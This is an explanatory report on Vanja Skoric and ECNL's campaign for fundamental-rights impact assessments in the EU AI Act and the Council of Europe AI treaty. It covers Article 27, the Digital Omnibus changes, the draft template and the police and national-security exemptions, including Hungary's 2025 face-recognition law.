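# Vanja Skoric and ECNL's advocacy for human-rights impact assessment in AI law

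## Vanja Skoric, ECNL and the idea of a human-rights impact assessment

Vanja Skoric is a human-rights lawyer from Croatia at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a foundation in The Hague that works on laws governing how people associate, protest and take part in public decisions. As program director, Skoric led ECNL's work on artificial intelligence. In much of that work, ECNL has called for anyone who builds or uses an AI system that could harm people to carry out a human-rights impact assessment. Such an assessment examines, before and during the system's use, whose rights it could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. ECNL has argued for including this duty in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and Article 27 of the AI Act contains a version of it.

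### Career and present role

According to the speaker profile at CPDP, a yearly European conference on privacy and data protection, Skoric has been a civil-society activist since 1999 and holds a law degree from Zagreb and a master's in public international law from Amsterdam. At ECNL, Skoric led work on AI and digital technology alongside work on the security, counter-terrorism and anti-money-laundering measures that affect civil society.

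*Vanja Skoric*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, describes Skoric as an external PhD candidate at the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, working on "inclusive normative design for AI systems". This research is about how the people a system affects can help decide what values and limits go into it. The profile is undated, so Skoric's PhD status may have changed.

Both profiles use the title of program director, which is out of date. ECNL's *Annual report 2025* (2026) lists Skoric as Creatives and Development Director in the structure that followed a governance reform in November 2025. Skoric is one of four directors with proxy powers under the executive director, Katerina Hadzi-Miceva Evans. ECNL's *Team* page gives the title as Director of Creatives and Development and lists Marlena Wisniak as Head of Digital. The new title probably came with the reform, though the annual report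 dates only the reform. ECNL's more recent work on AI is therefore not necessarily Skoric's.

### ECNL, its money and its route to AI

ECNL began in Hungary, where it supported the drafting of the first laws for civil-society organisations in Central and Eastern Europe, and moved to The Hague in 2018. It is a small organisation, with the equivalent of about 17 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and an income of €2.74 million that year. The European Union was the largest funder, giving about €980,000, or 36 per cent. The Ford Foundation gave about €604,000 and the Sigrid Rausing Trust about €393,000.

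Businesses supplied 1 per cent of ECNL's income, so it has little commercial money to lose by asking for stricter duties on companies. It depends much more on foundations and public bodies, including the EU, whose laws it tries to change. This leaves it exposed to funding cuts. According to ECNL, cuts across the sector and the end of US government funding opened an initial gap of up to a tenth of its annual budget in 2025.

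ECNL worked on anti-money-laundering rules before it took up AI, and it still does. These rules, which also target terrorist financing, require banks to check their customers, and a bank that regards non-profits as risky may refuse them an account. The EU adopted a new package of such rules in 2024, to apply from July 2027. ECNL and four partner groups then lobbied the European Banking Authority over the technical standards that set out the details. According to ECNL, the revised drafts no longer treat non-profit clients as raising a bank's risk or rank charitable crowdfunding as riskier than other kinds.

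In its *Impact Report 2025*, ECNL connects this field with AI, arguing that governments stretch the idea of national security to keep AI out of regulators' reach, above all in surveillance and counter-terrorism. ECNL objects to the security exemptions in both European laws for the same reason.

ECNL is a non-profit law group, and its broader reason for taking up AI is civic space, meaning the legal and practical room people have to associate, assemble, protest and speak on public matters. In *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022), its profile of itself for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, ECNL said the greatest technological threat was the mass of personal data that exposes people to profiling, surveillance and manipulation. It also complained that many civil-society groups stay away from policy debates because words like "artificial intelligence" intimidate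 them. ECNL wanted to bring those groups in, and sometimes to speak for them. It took part in the Council of Europe committee that did the preparatory work for the AI treaty, then represented the Council's conference of international non-governmental organisations in the committee that negotiated the text.

### Which documents are Skoric's

ECNL issues most of its papers on AI as an institution. These include *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021) and two papers issued jointly with Data & Society, an American research institute, in November 2021, one of which is *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act*. ECNL's method for involving the people a system affects is also institutional work. Amari Porter revised it for *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) under Wisniak's supervision.

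In 2022 Wisniak and Skoric submitted comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on its draft framework for managing AI risk. Two academic papers give the reasoning in more detail. Around 2023 Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, in *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, studied how Dutch public bodies assess the effects of AI and proposed a structure for improving those assessments. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (2024), by the same three, proposed criteria for choosing between assessment methods. Both papers list Skoric's university address, so they are better read as research than as ECNL policy. All three texts have co-authors, so it is hard to identify a view that is Skoric's alone.

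### Where the assessment comes from

Human-rights treaties bind states. International human-rights standards for companies come mainly from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, a company should practise "human rights due diligence", a continuing effort to find, prevent and reduce harms that it causes, contributes to, or is directly linked to through its products and services. An impact assessment is the investigative part of that effort.

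According to the UN Development Programme's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?*, companies usually carry out human-rights due diligence for a whole enterprise or sector, and seldom for one AI tool. A human-rights impact assessment for AI covers a single system in a single setting. It also has to work for public bodies, which are already legally bound to respect human rights.

Skoric and colleagues favour human rights over the many codes of AI ethics as the standard for assessing AI, because most countries have accepted human-rights treaties and decades of court rulings have established what each right means. Those rulings include a method for weighing a right against other interests, which leaves less room for what they call the "my ethics against yours" argument. This seems right, but a court usually weighs an interference that has already happened and whose facts are available, while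 an assessment team has to predict one. Skoric and colleagues also concede that there is a "translation gap" between a legal idea such as fairness and anything an engineer can measure.

### The steps, in one example

Suppose a city buys software that scores benefit recipients on their likelihood of fraud, and sends investigators to those with high scores. Methods for assessing the software's impact on human rights differ in detail. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advisory note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026) groups the work into planning, scoping and risk identification, followed by risk analysis and management.

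The team first scopes the system by writing down what it is for, what data it uses and what legal basis the city has. Skoric and colleagues insist on a narrow statement of purpose, and give "addressing crime" and "protection of national security" as examples of purposes that are too vague. "Choosing which claimants to visit at home" would be specific enough to test. The team should also ask whether the city needs AI for this at all, since some apparent fraud may come from a confusing form.

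Next, the team identifies who could be harmed and which rights are at stake. A stopped payment harms claimants and their children, and some people with a valid claim may give up applying. The rights include privacy, social security, equal treatment and a fair chance to contest a decision. Wisniak and Skoric argue that affected groups should help set the assessment's priorities and help decide whether to use the system.

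The next step is to judge the severity and likelihood of each harm. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025), the proceedings of an American symposium, breaks severity into the number of people a harm could reach, its seriousness, and how far it could be repaired. Suppose the city has 20,000 claimants, of whom 2 per cent, or 400, are cheating. A score that correctly flags three quarters of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 300 cheats and 980 honest claimants, so more than three in four of the people investigated have done nothing wrong. If an investigator only visits them politely, the harm is widespread but mild. If the city stops their payments because of the score, some will fall behind on rent and may be evicted, which repaying the benefit six months later would not undo.

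Mitigation follows from that. The city could require a caseworker to confirm each suspicion before any payment stops, or remove data that stands in for ethnicity, such as neighbourhood. How much it can do depends partly on leverage, since changing its own procedure is easier than changing a supplier's model. It may also have to drop the project. To help with that decision Skoric and colleagues adapt the "three-part test" that courts use for restrictions on rights:

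- Is the intended purpose lawful?
- Does the system achieve it?
- Is the system necessary, and proportionate to its effect on rights?

The more serious the likely harm, the greater the benefit must be, and if the system would infringe a right in a way the law forbids outright, the developers should not build it. The decision is harder when an alternative intrudes less but works slightly less well, as random checks might for the city.

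The last steps are publication and review. Wisniak and Skoric want the findings published, with trade secrets protected, so that people can examine them and go to court if necessary. They also want the assessment repeated from the first idea for a system until after it is in use, with outside assessors or an oversight body involved. The AI Act is less demanding on timing. Its recitals, quoted in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), call for an assessment before the system goes into use and an update when the organisation using it "considers that any of the relevant factors have changed", which leaves the organisation to decide when an update is needed.

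### How it differs from a data protection impact assessment

Many organisations in Europe already know a similar exercise, the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires when processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk. For the fraud score, that assessment would cover which records the city links, on what grounds, how long it keeps them, and how this could harm claimants.

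Human-rights impact assessments overlap with data protection impact assessments more than advocates sometimes acknowledge. The GDPR also covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a thorough data protection assessment could address discrimination. But it starts with the handling of personal data, whereas a human-rights assessment starts with people and everything the system may do to them. If a city used anonymous statistics to rank whole neighbourhoods for inspection, the GDPR might not apply, yet the residents of a poor district could still face far more intrusion than anyone else.

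Strict legal duties under the older instrument led to templates, checklists and training, and Skoric and colleagues recommend the same for human-rights assessments. They treat environmental impact assessments as a warning. These assessments also take place before a project starts, and critics have faulted them for poor consultation, weak reports, high cost and little monitoring afterwards.

Early experience in the Netherlands suggests the warning is apt. The same paper draws on interviews with 15 people who develop or assess AI in Dutch public institutions. Most of the cases had no official or clear process for assessing impact, and it was not always clear who could approve a system. Teams piloting a Dutch human-rights assessment found it useful for starting a discussion, but then got stuck on the trade-offs that the three-part test is meant to settle. The sample is small and from one country,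 and the method was new at the time. Still, these findings make the claim that human-rights law comes with a ready-made balancing method look optimistic, at least for a team without a lawyer.

One of ECNL's 2021 papers with Data & Society, as summarised in ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021), warns of assessments done for show and of "human rights washing", where the paperwork makes a harmful system look respectable. Publication and outside oversight are the features most likely to prevent this, but they are also the ones an organisation has most reason to resist.

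### The two laws and their vocabulary

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA). "Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for the rights in its Charter.

The Framework Convention is the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its accompanying assessment method, HUDERIA, is non-binding.

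The debate relies on three terms from the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, as the software company does in the example. A deployer, called a "user" in drafts of the Act, uses the system in a professional capacity, as the city does. A high-risk system belongs to one of the categories that carry the Act's main duties, including the uses listed in Annex III. That list covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so the city's fraud score would probably count. The distinction between provider and deployer matters because a good assessment needs both the provider's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the claimants.

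ECNL objected early to building the law on such categories. In 2021 it urged the European Commission to treat risk as risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, rather than focus on operational and external factors as the Commission's plan did. Skoric and colleagues argue that no fixed list can settle in advance how dangerous a system is, because that depends on where and how someone uses it. A list does tell a small company beforehand whether the law applies to it. Skoric and colleagues also acknowledge that the most complete assessment method they reviewed would probably be too burdensome for small-scale AI, and they suggest a lighter version for it. The Council of Europe's early outline for its treaty similarly included a short first review to determine whether a system needed the full assessment.

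## The campaign for a fundamental-rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act

### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems into risk levels in advance and placed most of the duties for high-risk systems on providers, who would usually check their own products against technical requirements. Organisations using those products would have to follow the instructions, supply relevant data and monitor how the systems ran. A city could therefore have used a fraud-scoring system without assessing how it would affect claimants.

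Checking an AI system as a product cannot catch harms that come from the setting in which it is used. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a joint paper that ECNL helped to draft, gives the example of a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement but still violates people's rights when a particular shopping centre installs it. The groups behind the paper also worried that if providers alone judged the risks, large technology companies would end up setting the terms on which governments provide public services.

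ECNL had raised the problem in July 2021 in *ECNL Position Statement on the EU AI Act*, which Wisniak drafted with support from Skoric and Francesca Fanucci. ECNL argued that users should carry out human-rights impact assessments because they understand the setting best. They should do so before using a system and continuously afterwards, in close consultation with the people affected. ECNL wanted an assessment to be the starting point for regulating any AI system, whether or not it was on the high-risk list. It also distrusted checks that providers run on themselves and asked for an outside audit. As evidence of support, it cited a Council of Europe consultation in which most respondents favoured human-rights impact assessments. This is weak evidence, since respondents to such consultations are largely self-selected.

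On 30 November 2021 a coalition took the demand to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, in a public statement. *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* (Pingen, 2022) reported 115 organisations behind the statement. EDRi later reported 123, probably because more groups signed after publication. The coalition's demand was narrower than ECNL's, as it wanted users to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before deploying any high-risk system.

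### ECNL's amendments of April 2022

Four months later ECNL drafted amendments setting out its own, wider version. *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* (2022) summarises the proposal, and *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* contains the wording. ECNL issued both as an institution. The proposal built on ECNL's earlier research and on proposals from the Council of Europe committee that prepared the AI treaty. ECNL pointed to the Dutch interior ministry's human-rights assessment for algorithms as a sign that governments would accept a duty to carry out such assessments.

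The plan had two levels. For a system outside the high-risk list, both the provider and the user would complete a basic checklist to find out whether it was likely to put fundamental rights at high risk. If it was, a full assessment would follow. The checklist would have caught dangerous systems that the Commission's list had missed. For a listed high-risk system, both the provider and the user would go straight to the full assessment.

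The draft articles do not quite match the plan. Proposed Article 28b applied one set of criteria to "all users of AI systems", so a shop with a simple chatbot would have faced the same list as a police force. The two levels appear only in ECNL's explanation, which left the details to a method that the Commission would adopt later. Under Article 28b, the user had to cover at least:

- the purpose for which it would use the system
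- where and for how long it would use it
- whether the system was lawful, including under fundamental-rights and accessibility law
- the likely impact on fundamental rights, including indirect effects
- any specific risk to marginalised or vulnerable people, or of deepening inequality
- the foreseeable effect on the environment, such as energy use
- any other harm to the public interest
- the steps it would take against each harm, and how well they were likely to work

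A separate Article 28a first required the user to define which people and groups the system would affect. During the assessment, the user had to notify bodies such as equality authorities, consumer agencies and data protection authorities so that they could contribute. If the system posed a particular risk to one group, the user also had to notify organisations representing that group. Participation was modest, because the draft did not oblige the user to respond to the contributions.

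Users would publish the results when registering a system and repeat the assessment for each new deployment. The strictest rule, in the second paragraph of Article 28b, barred users from putting a system into use if they could not identify adequate steps to reduce the risks.

Providers of high-risk systems had a parallel duty covering seven of the eight criteria, excluding the place and duration of use. If a provider had no adequate answer to the risks, the outside certification body would refuse a certificate. But the proposal let providers of most Annex III systems certify themselves, so this sanction would have had limited reach.

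ECNL argued that the assessments were affordable. A basic check should cost a provider little unless the system really was high-risk, and it would give early warning of problems that might block the product later. Standards bodies were already working on methods, and Facebook and Open Loop, a policy-testing programme, had tried out an impact assessment framework with ten European start-ups. Many public bodies already had to write data protection impact assessments, and the new assessment would add to these. Assessing a system in advance would also help a user facing questions of liability. But ECNL gave no figure in euros, and a trial with ten companies that build AI is weak evidence of the cost to a town hall that buys it. The argument also relies on the light version of the assessment, which the draft of Article 28b left out.

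### From Parliament's text to Article 27

The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 contained no fundamental-rights impact assessment. Parliament's position of June 2023 included one in a new Article 29a, which required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact in the specific context of use. The first two items in the assessment, on purpose and on geographic and temporal scope, were almost word for word those of ECNL's draft. Parliament also kept the draft's environmental item, and deployers that could not produce a plan to mitigate the harms had to refrain from using the system. The consultation requirement was weaker, since deployers were to involve representatives of affected groups "to the best extent possible" and small and medium-sized companies were exempt from it.

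Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The Act kept the assessment in a reduced form, as Article 27. In their joint analysis *Packed with loopholes* (2024), ECNL, the rights group Liberties and the European Civic Forum wrote that they had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for FRIAs".

The overlap in wording is good evidence that civil society influenced Parliament, but not that ECNL was decisive, because the coalition's amendments contained nearly the same criteria and nine organisations contributed to them. Others also applied pressure. In March 2022 the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, questioned in Brussels whether the Act's checks on developers were enough. In September 2023 more than a hundred academics backed an appeal from the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre, to keep the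 assessment in the law. Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had to persuade governments that had not proposed the assessment.

A better test is what ECNL's own draft added to the coalition's: a check for systems outside the high-risk list and a separate impact assessment by providers. Neither is in Parliament's text or in Article 27. The three organisations can therefore fairly claim a shared success, but their claim is too generous if it means that they did the convincing alone.

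Article 27 is much narrower than the 2022 draft. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems in finance and insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with a high-risk system does not have to assess the system's effect on their rights. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide, lists the required contents of an assessment, which are mostly descriptions. The deployer then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. Consultation appears only in a recital, part of the Act's non-binding introduction. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* quotes the recital, under which deployers "could involve" affected groups and civil society.

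| | ECNL's proposal, April 2022 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All users, and providers as well | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Which systems | All AI systems, with a lighter check planned for those off the high-risk list | High-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
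| What is assessed | Eight criteria, including legality, indirect effects, the environment and whether the mitigation will work | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who is affected; specific risks of harm; human oversight; measures if harm occurs |
| Consultation | Duty to notify authorities, stakeholders and representatives of groups at particular risk, to obtain their input | No duty; a recital suggests it |
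| Publication | Results, at registration | Public authorities register a summary, with exceptions |
| Does a bad result stop deployment? | Yes, if adequate mitigation is lacking | No such rule |

The city's fraud score, which flags 1,280 people, of whom 980 are honest, illustrates the difference. Under ECNL's text, the city would notify the equality body and the data protection authority. If the score affected migrant families most, for instance, the city would also notify an organisation that represents them. It would have to verify that the score was lawful and explain how it would protect the 980 honest people. Having a caseworker review every file might be enough. But if the city had only one caseworker for all 1,280 files and planned to stop payments immediately, it would have no adequate mitigation and could not use the score. The supplier would also have made its own assessment, and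 claimants could read the findings of both assessments.

Article 27 also applies to the city, since it is a public body and Annex III covers benefit decisions. The city describes how it will use the score, names claimants as the people affected, and lists wrongful suspicion and lost income among the risks. It describes the caseworker's role, sets up a complaints procedure, then notifies the regulator and registers a summary. Article 27 does not prevent the city from then stopping 980 honest people's payments. Benefit law, the GDPR and equal-treatment rules might, but claimants would often have to enforce them in court after their payments had stopped.

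### Too weak, or too heavy?

The first criticism that ECNL, Liberties and the European Civic Forum made in April 2024 matches that result. They said deployers must list possible effects on rights but have no clear obligation to judge whether those effects are acceptable or to prevent them, and only have to plan for what happens once a risk materialises. This is slightly too harsh, because deployers must also describe human oversight, a safeguard that should work before harm occurs, though describing it does not show that it is adequate.

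The other two criticisms are that negotiators removed the requirement to consult civil society and affected people, and that the public sees only a summary of the results, with police and migration authorities disclosing even less. Private deployers have to disclose less than the three groups suggested, because the duty to register covers only public authorities and those acting for them. A bank that refuses loans based on a credit score does not have to publish anything.

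They also pointed out that a deployer's duty depends on the provider's decision. If a provider decides that a system in a high-risk category poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, the deployer's obligations no longer apply either. This exemption might cover a tool that only sorts incoming claims by completeness, but it should not cover the fraud score, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

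CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, made similar complaints in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), criticising the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, was more favourable. It welcomed the duty and focused on making it effective, asking for guidance and for public consultation on the template that the Act required the Commission's AI Office to write.

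Among scholars who treat Article 27 as workable, Alessandro Mantelero has done the most to show how to apply it. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* sets out the elements of a model template to supply the method that the law lacks. Mantelero's 2026 advisory note also has a section on participation, which Article 27 omits. This work is compatible with the critics' objections, because Article 27 allows a conscientious deployer to do a good assessment but has so few procedural requirements that deployers can comply by doing very little.

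Industry objected that the Act demands too much. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), some industry actors wanted to remove the assessment altogether when the EU revised the Act this year. Their case is reasonable, since a bank or town hall that has written a data protection impact assessment has to describe the same system, the same people and many of the same risks again, often with little access to the model. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers accepted the complaint in general terms, acknowledging "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But they attributed it to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, which does not show that the impact assessment itself is too burdensome.

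ECNL and its partners replied in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments, so a fundamental-rights impact assessment would not simply repeat that work. They argued that if the duty is difficult to meet, the remedy is guidance, usable tools and properly funded authorities.

Tools to help with assessments have begun to appear. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes a free desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each right affected. Such software makes an assessment cheaper to organise and record, but someone still has to investigate what happens to a family whose benefits stop, and that work is likely to be slower and more expensive. Neither the recitals nor the groups' reply gives the cost of a single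 assessment, so the dispute over cost still rests largely on assertion. The narrow scope of Article 27 weakens the industry case, since most private deployers do not have to carry out an assessment.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as a simplification. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. ECNL welcomed the survival of the fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27, while EDRi warned of a shortcut around it. The Omnibus replaces only the fourth and fifth paragraphs of the article. It does not change who must carry out an assessment, what the assessment must cover or the duty to notify the regulator.

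The old fourth paragraph provided that, where the two overlapped, the fundamental-rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment, without explaining how. Under the new version, a deployer that has already met part of the duty in its data protection assessment may refer to the relevant sections or copy them in. It may do so "when conducting the fundamental rights impact assessment", so it still has to carry one out. The new fifth paragraph requires the template to allow for such references.

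EDRi and its partners fear that deployers will claim the older document covers everything and skip the rest. That would breach this wording, though a regulator would have to read both documents closely to notice. ECNL itself had proposed linking the two. Its 2022 draft had users carry out the assessments together and publish one as an addendum to the other, and in May 2026 ECNL noted that its own guide recommended cross-references.

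The postponement matters more. It moves the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, under the Regulation, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so a city that installed a fraud-scoring system in 2026 might have no assessment until then. A bank with an older credit-scoring system has no final deadline and, on a plain reading, may never have to assess that system if its design stays the same.

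With the Omnibus, the Commission also wanted to let providers exempt themselves without registering the exemption in the EU's public database. Lawmakers kept the registration but dropped the requirement to list the provider's reasons and the countries where the system is available. A claimants' group could still find out that a provider had declared a benefits tool not to be high-risk, and that the city therefore owed no assessment, but the entry would not explain the provider's decision.

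### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the AI Office published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026), the office prepared the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and added an explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers must use it to carry out the assessment and notify the regulator. An online version will follow.

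The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their own systems. It said it would seek a balance of sectors, sizes and countries if it had to choose among the volunteers. People affected by such systems can respond through the public consultation, which partly meets ENNHRI's request.

In 2024 ECNL and its partners hoped that the template would fix some of the article's weaknesses, and promised to contribute to it. However, the draft template follows the structure of Article 27's first paragraph, which has no item on consultation. The AI Office could add a question about whom the deployer consulted, but a deployer could lawfully answer "nobody". The question might still be worth including, because the regulator would see the answer.

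## Exemptions for police and national security, and their effect on protest

Police and intelligence services can do the most damage to civic space, yet the AI Act exempts them from more of its rules than it does local governments or banks. ECNL has contested these exemptions since 2022, mostly in papers published under its own name or with other groups rather than under Skoric's name.

### How AI can discourage protest

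People in a large crowd are normally anonymous to the police, but face recognition lets police identify them by comparing footage of a march with passport photographs. ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) argues that many people will stay away from a peaceful protest if they know the police may scan, identify and punish them for joining. On this argument, the harm comes from the expectation of being identified, so it can occur even if the police never fine anyone.

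Face recognition has already led to the arrest of a protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police identified him from images posted online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

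ECNL also objects to the profiling of activists. Its standard example is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) describes Pegasus as a product nominally for national security that governments have allegedly also used for ordinary policing, with human-rights violations around the world.

There is less evidence that surveillance keeps people at home. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify participants. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the marches in Budapest and Pécs, but the Budapest march drew a record crowd, which ECNL puts at 200,000 to 300,000. This turnout counts against a simple version of the deterrence argument, but a ban on a famous march also attracts people who want to defy it, and turnout figures do not count those who stayed away, such as a teacher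 afraid of losing a job. A deterrent effect is plausible, and probably stronger at small local protests, but ECNL has not measured it.

### The exemptions one by one

The broadest exemption is in Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Neither the Act's bans nor its fundamental-rights impact assessment applies to them. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind intelligence services, so ECNL and its partners overstated the effect when they called it a "rights-free zone", but the Act does not require anyone to examine the risks beforehand. Under the Act's recitals, it still covers a product sold for both intelligence work and policing, and a security system that police later use in a criminal investigation.

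Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means matching people's faces or other bodily features against a database as they pass. The ban has exceptions for:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

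A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. The impact assessment has more force here than elsewhere in the Act, because police must complete one before they get approval. ECNL and its partners still fear that police will use the exceptions to identify and harass protesters. The four-year threshold excludes most protest offences, but cameras used to find one suspect at a demonstration still scan everyone who walks past.

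ECNL and its partners also said that police could skip the impact assessment in urgent cases. The final text does not support this for real-time face recognition. In urgent cases, Article 5 lets police start before they register the system and before a judge approves the use, provided they request approval within 24 hours, but it does not waive the assessment. A separate emergency rule lets police use a high-risk system before its provider completes the usual conformity checks. Article 27 allows an exemption from the duty to notify the regulator in that situation, so the regulator may not receive the police's assessment. Police can also reuse an earlier assessment for similar cases, so an urgent operation may rely on one written long before.

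Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national regulators can see. They must still carry out the assessment and notify the regulator, but Article 49 leaves the summary of the assessment out of even this restricted entry. A group that suspects police of scanning demonstrations cannot use the database to find out whether such a system exists.

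Some of the Act's bans also do not cover the police. The ban on emotion recognition applies only to workplaces and education, and the ban on sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies has an exception for law enforcement. Caterina Rodelli of the digital-rights group Access Now told Computer Weekly, in *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, that the Act creates a "separate parallel framework" for police and migration authorities. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, agreed that governments had weakened the bans, but said that without the Act there would be no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable.

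### Article 4(2) and the case law

Governments base the national security exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military AI. Later that year Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations, added national security to the exclusion, citing Article 4(2). ECNL and its partners wrote in 2024 that the exemption was added to the Act in the last stages of the negotiations, but ECNL's 2022 paper shows that governments had proposed it more than two years earlier.

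In that paper, which seven other groups endorsed, ECNL argued that nobody can know in advance that a technology will be used only for national security. A developer does not build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. ECNL also warned that governments could bring back banned systems by relabelling them as security tools. It saw no conflict with Article 4(2), because the Act sets basic standards for products and leaves security policy to governments.

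ECNL proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations with military or defence implications under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also proposed that any national security exemption be "without prejudice to the application of Union law" to activities already subject to it. ECNL explained that each use of the exemption should be strictly necessary and proportionate, but did not include this test in the proposed article. A government could have accepted the wording and still argued that its intelligence work was not subject to EU law.

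The main judgment ECNL cites is *La Quadrature du Net*, which the EU's Court of Justice issued in October 2020. It concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications and locations. ECNL relies on two points from the judgment:

- A state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.
- National security means preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism.

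The court still allowed such record-keeping for a limited period when a serious threat was genuine and either present or foreseeable, with review by a court or independent body. This is close to the case-by-case justification that ECNL wants.

But the judgment does not show that the AI Act's exemption is unlawful. The court applied EU law because the French and Belgian measures imposed duties on private companies regulated by an EU directive. It accepted that the directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself without imposing such duties. The AI Act also excludes private companies' work for national security, which removes the court's reason for applying EU law. The judgment also does not oblige the EU to regulate every use of AI that it could.

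In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) is closer to ECNL's view, arguing that the exemption contravenes earlier case law and that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line. Vogiatzoglou adds that the exemption may be limited in practice because national security is hard to separate from public security. The judgment is probably more useful for challenging a particular abuse, such as a government calling a peaceful march a national security threat, than for challenging the exemption as a whole.

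Campaigners can also seek stricter rules from national parliaments. In November 2025 the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan published recommendations for national safeguards and transparent oversight, as it explained in EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025).

### Hungary's 2025 law

On 18 March 2025, about six weeks after the Act's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. They banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, made attendance an infraction punishable by a fine, and allowed face recognition for all infractions. Previously, police could use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence.

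The ban soon extended beyond Pride. According to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026), a court accepted that even discussing transgender issues violated the new rule. In June 2025 organisers planned a march against the ban itself. Police prohibited that too, arguing that the organisers had merely "repackaged" the event.

The legal analysis in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, written jointly with ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, explains how the system works. Police send a still image to a forensic institute's system, which compares it with a register built from identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the standard procedure, two experts must independently confirm a match. For infractions, police connect to the system directly, receive the five closest matches, at least four of which must be the wrong person, and decide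 for themselves which one is the suspect.

The groups argued that this breaches the ban on real-time identification. None of the exceptions applies, since attending a banned march leads only to a fine and organising one carries at most a year in prison, below the four-year threshold.

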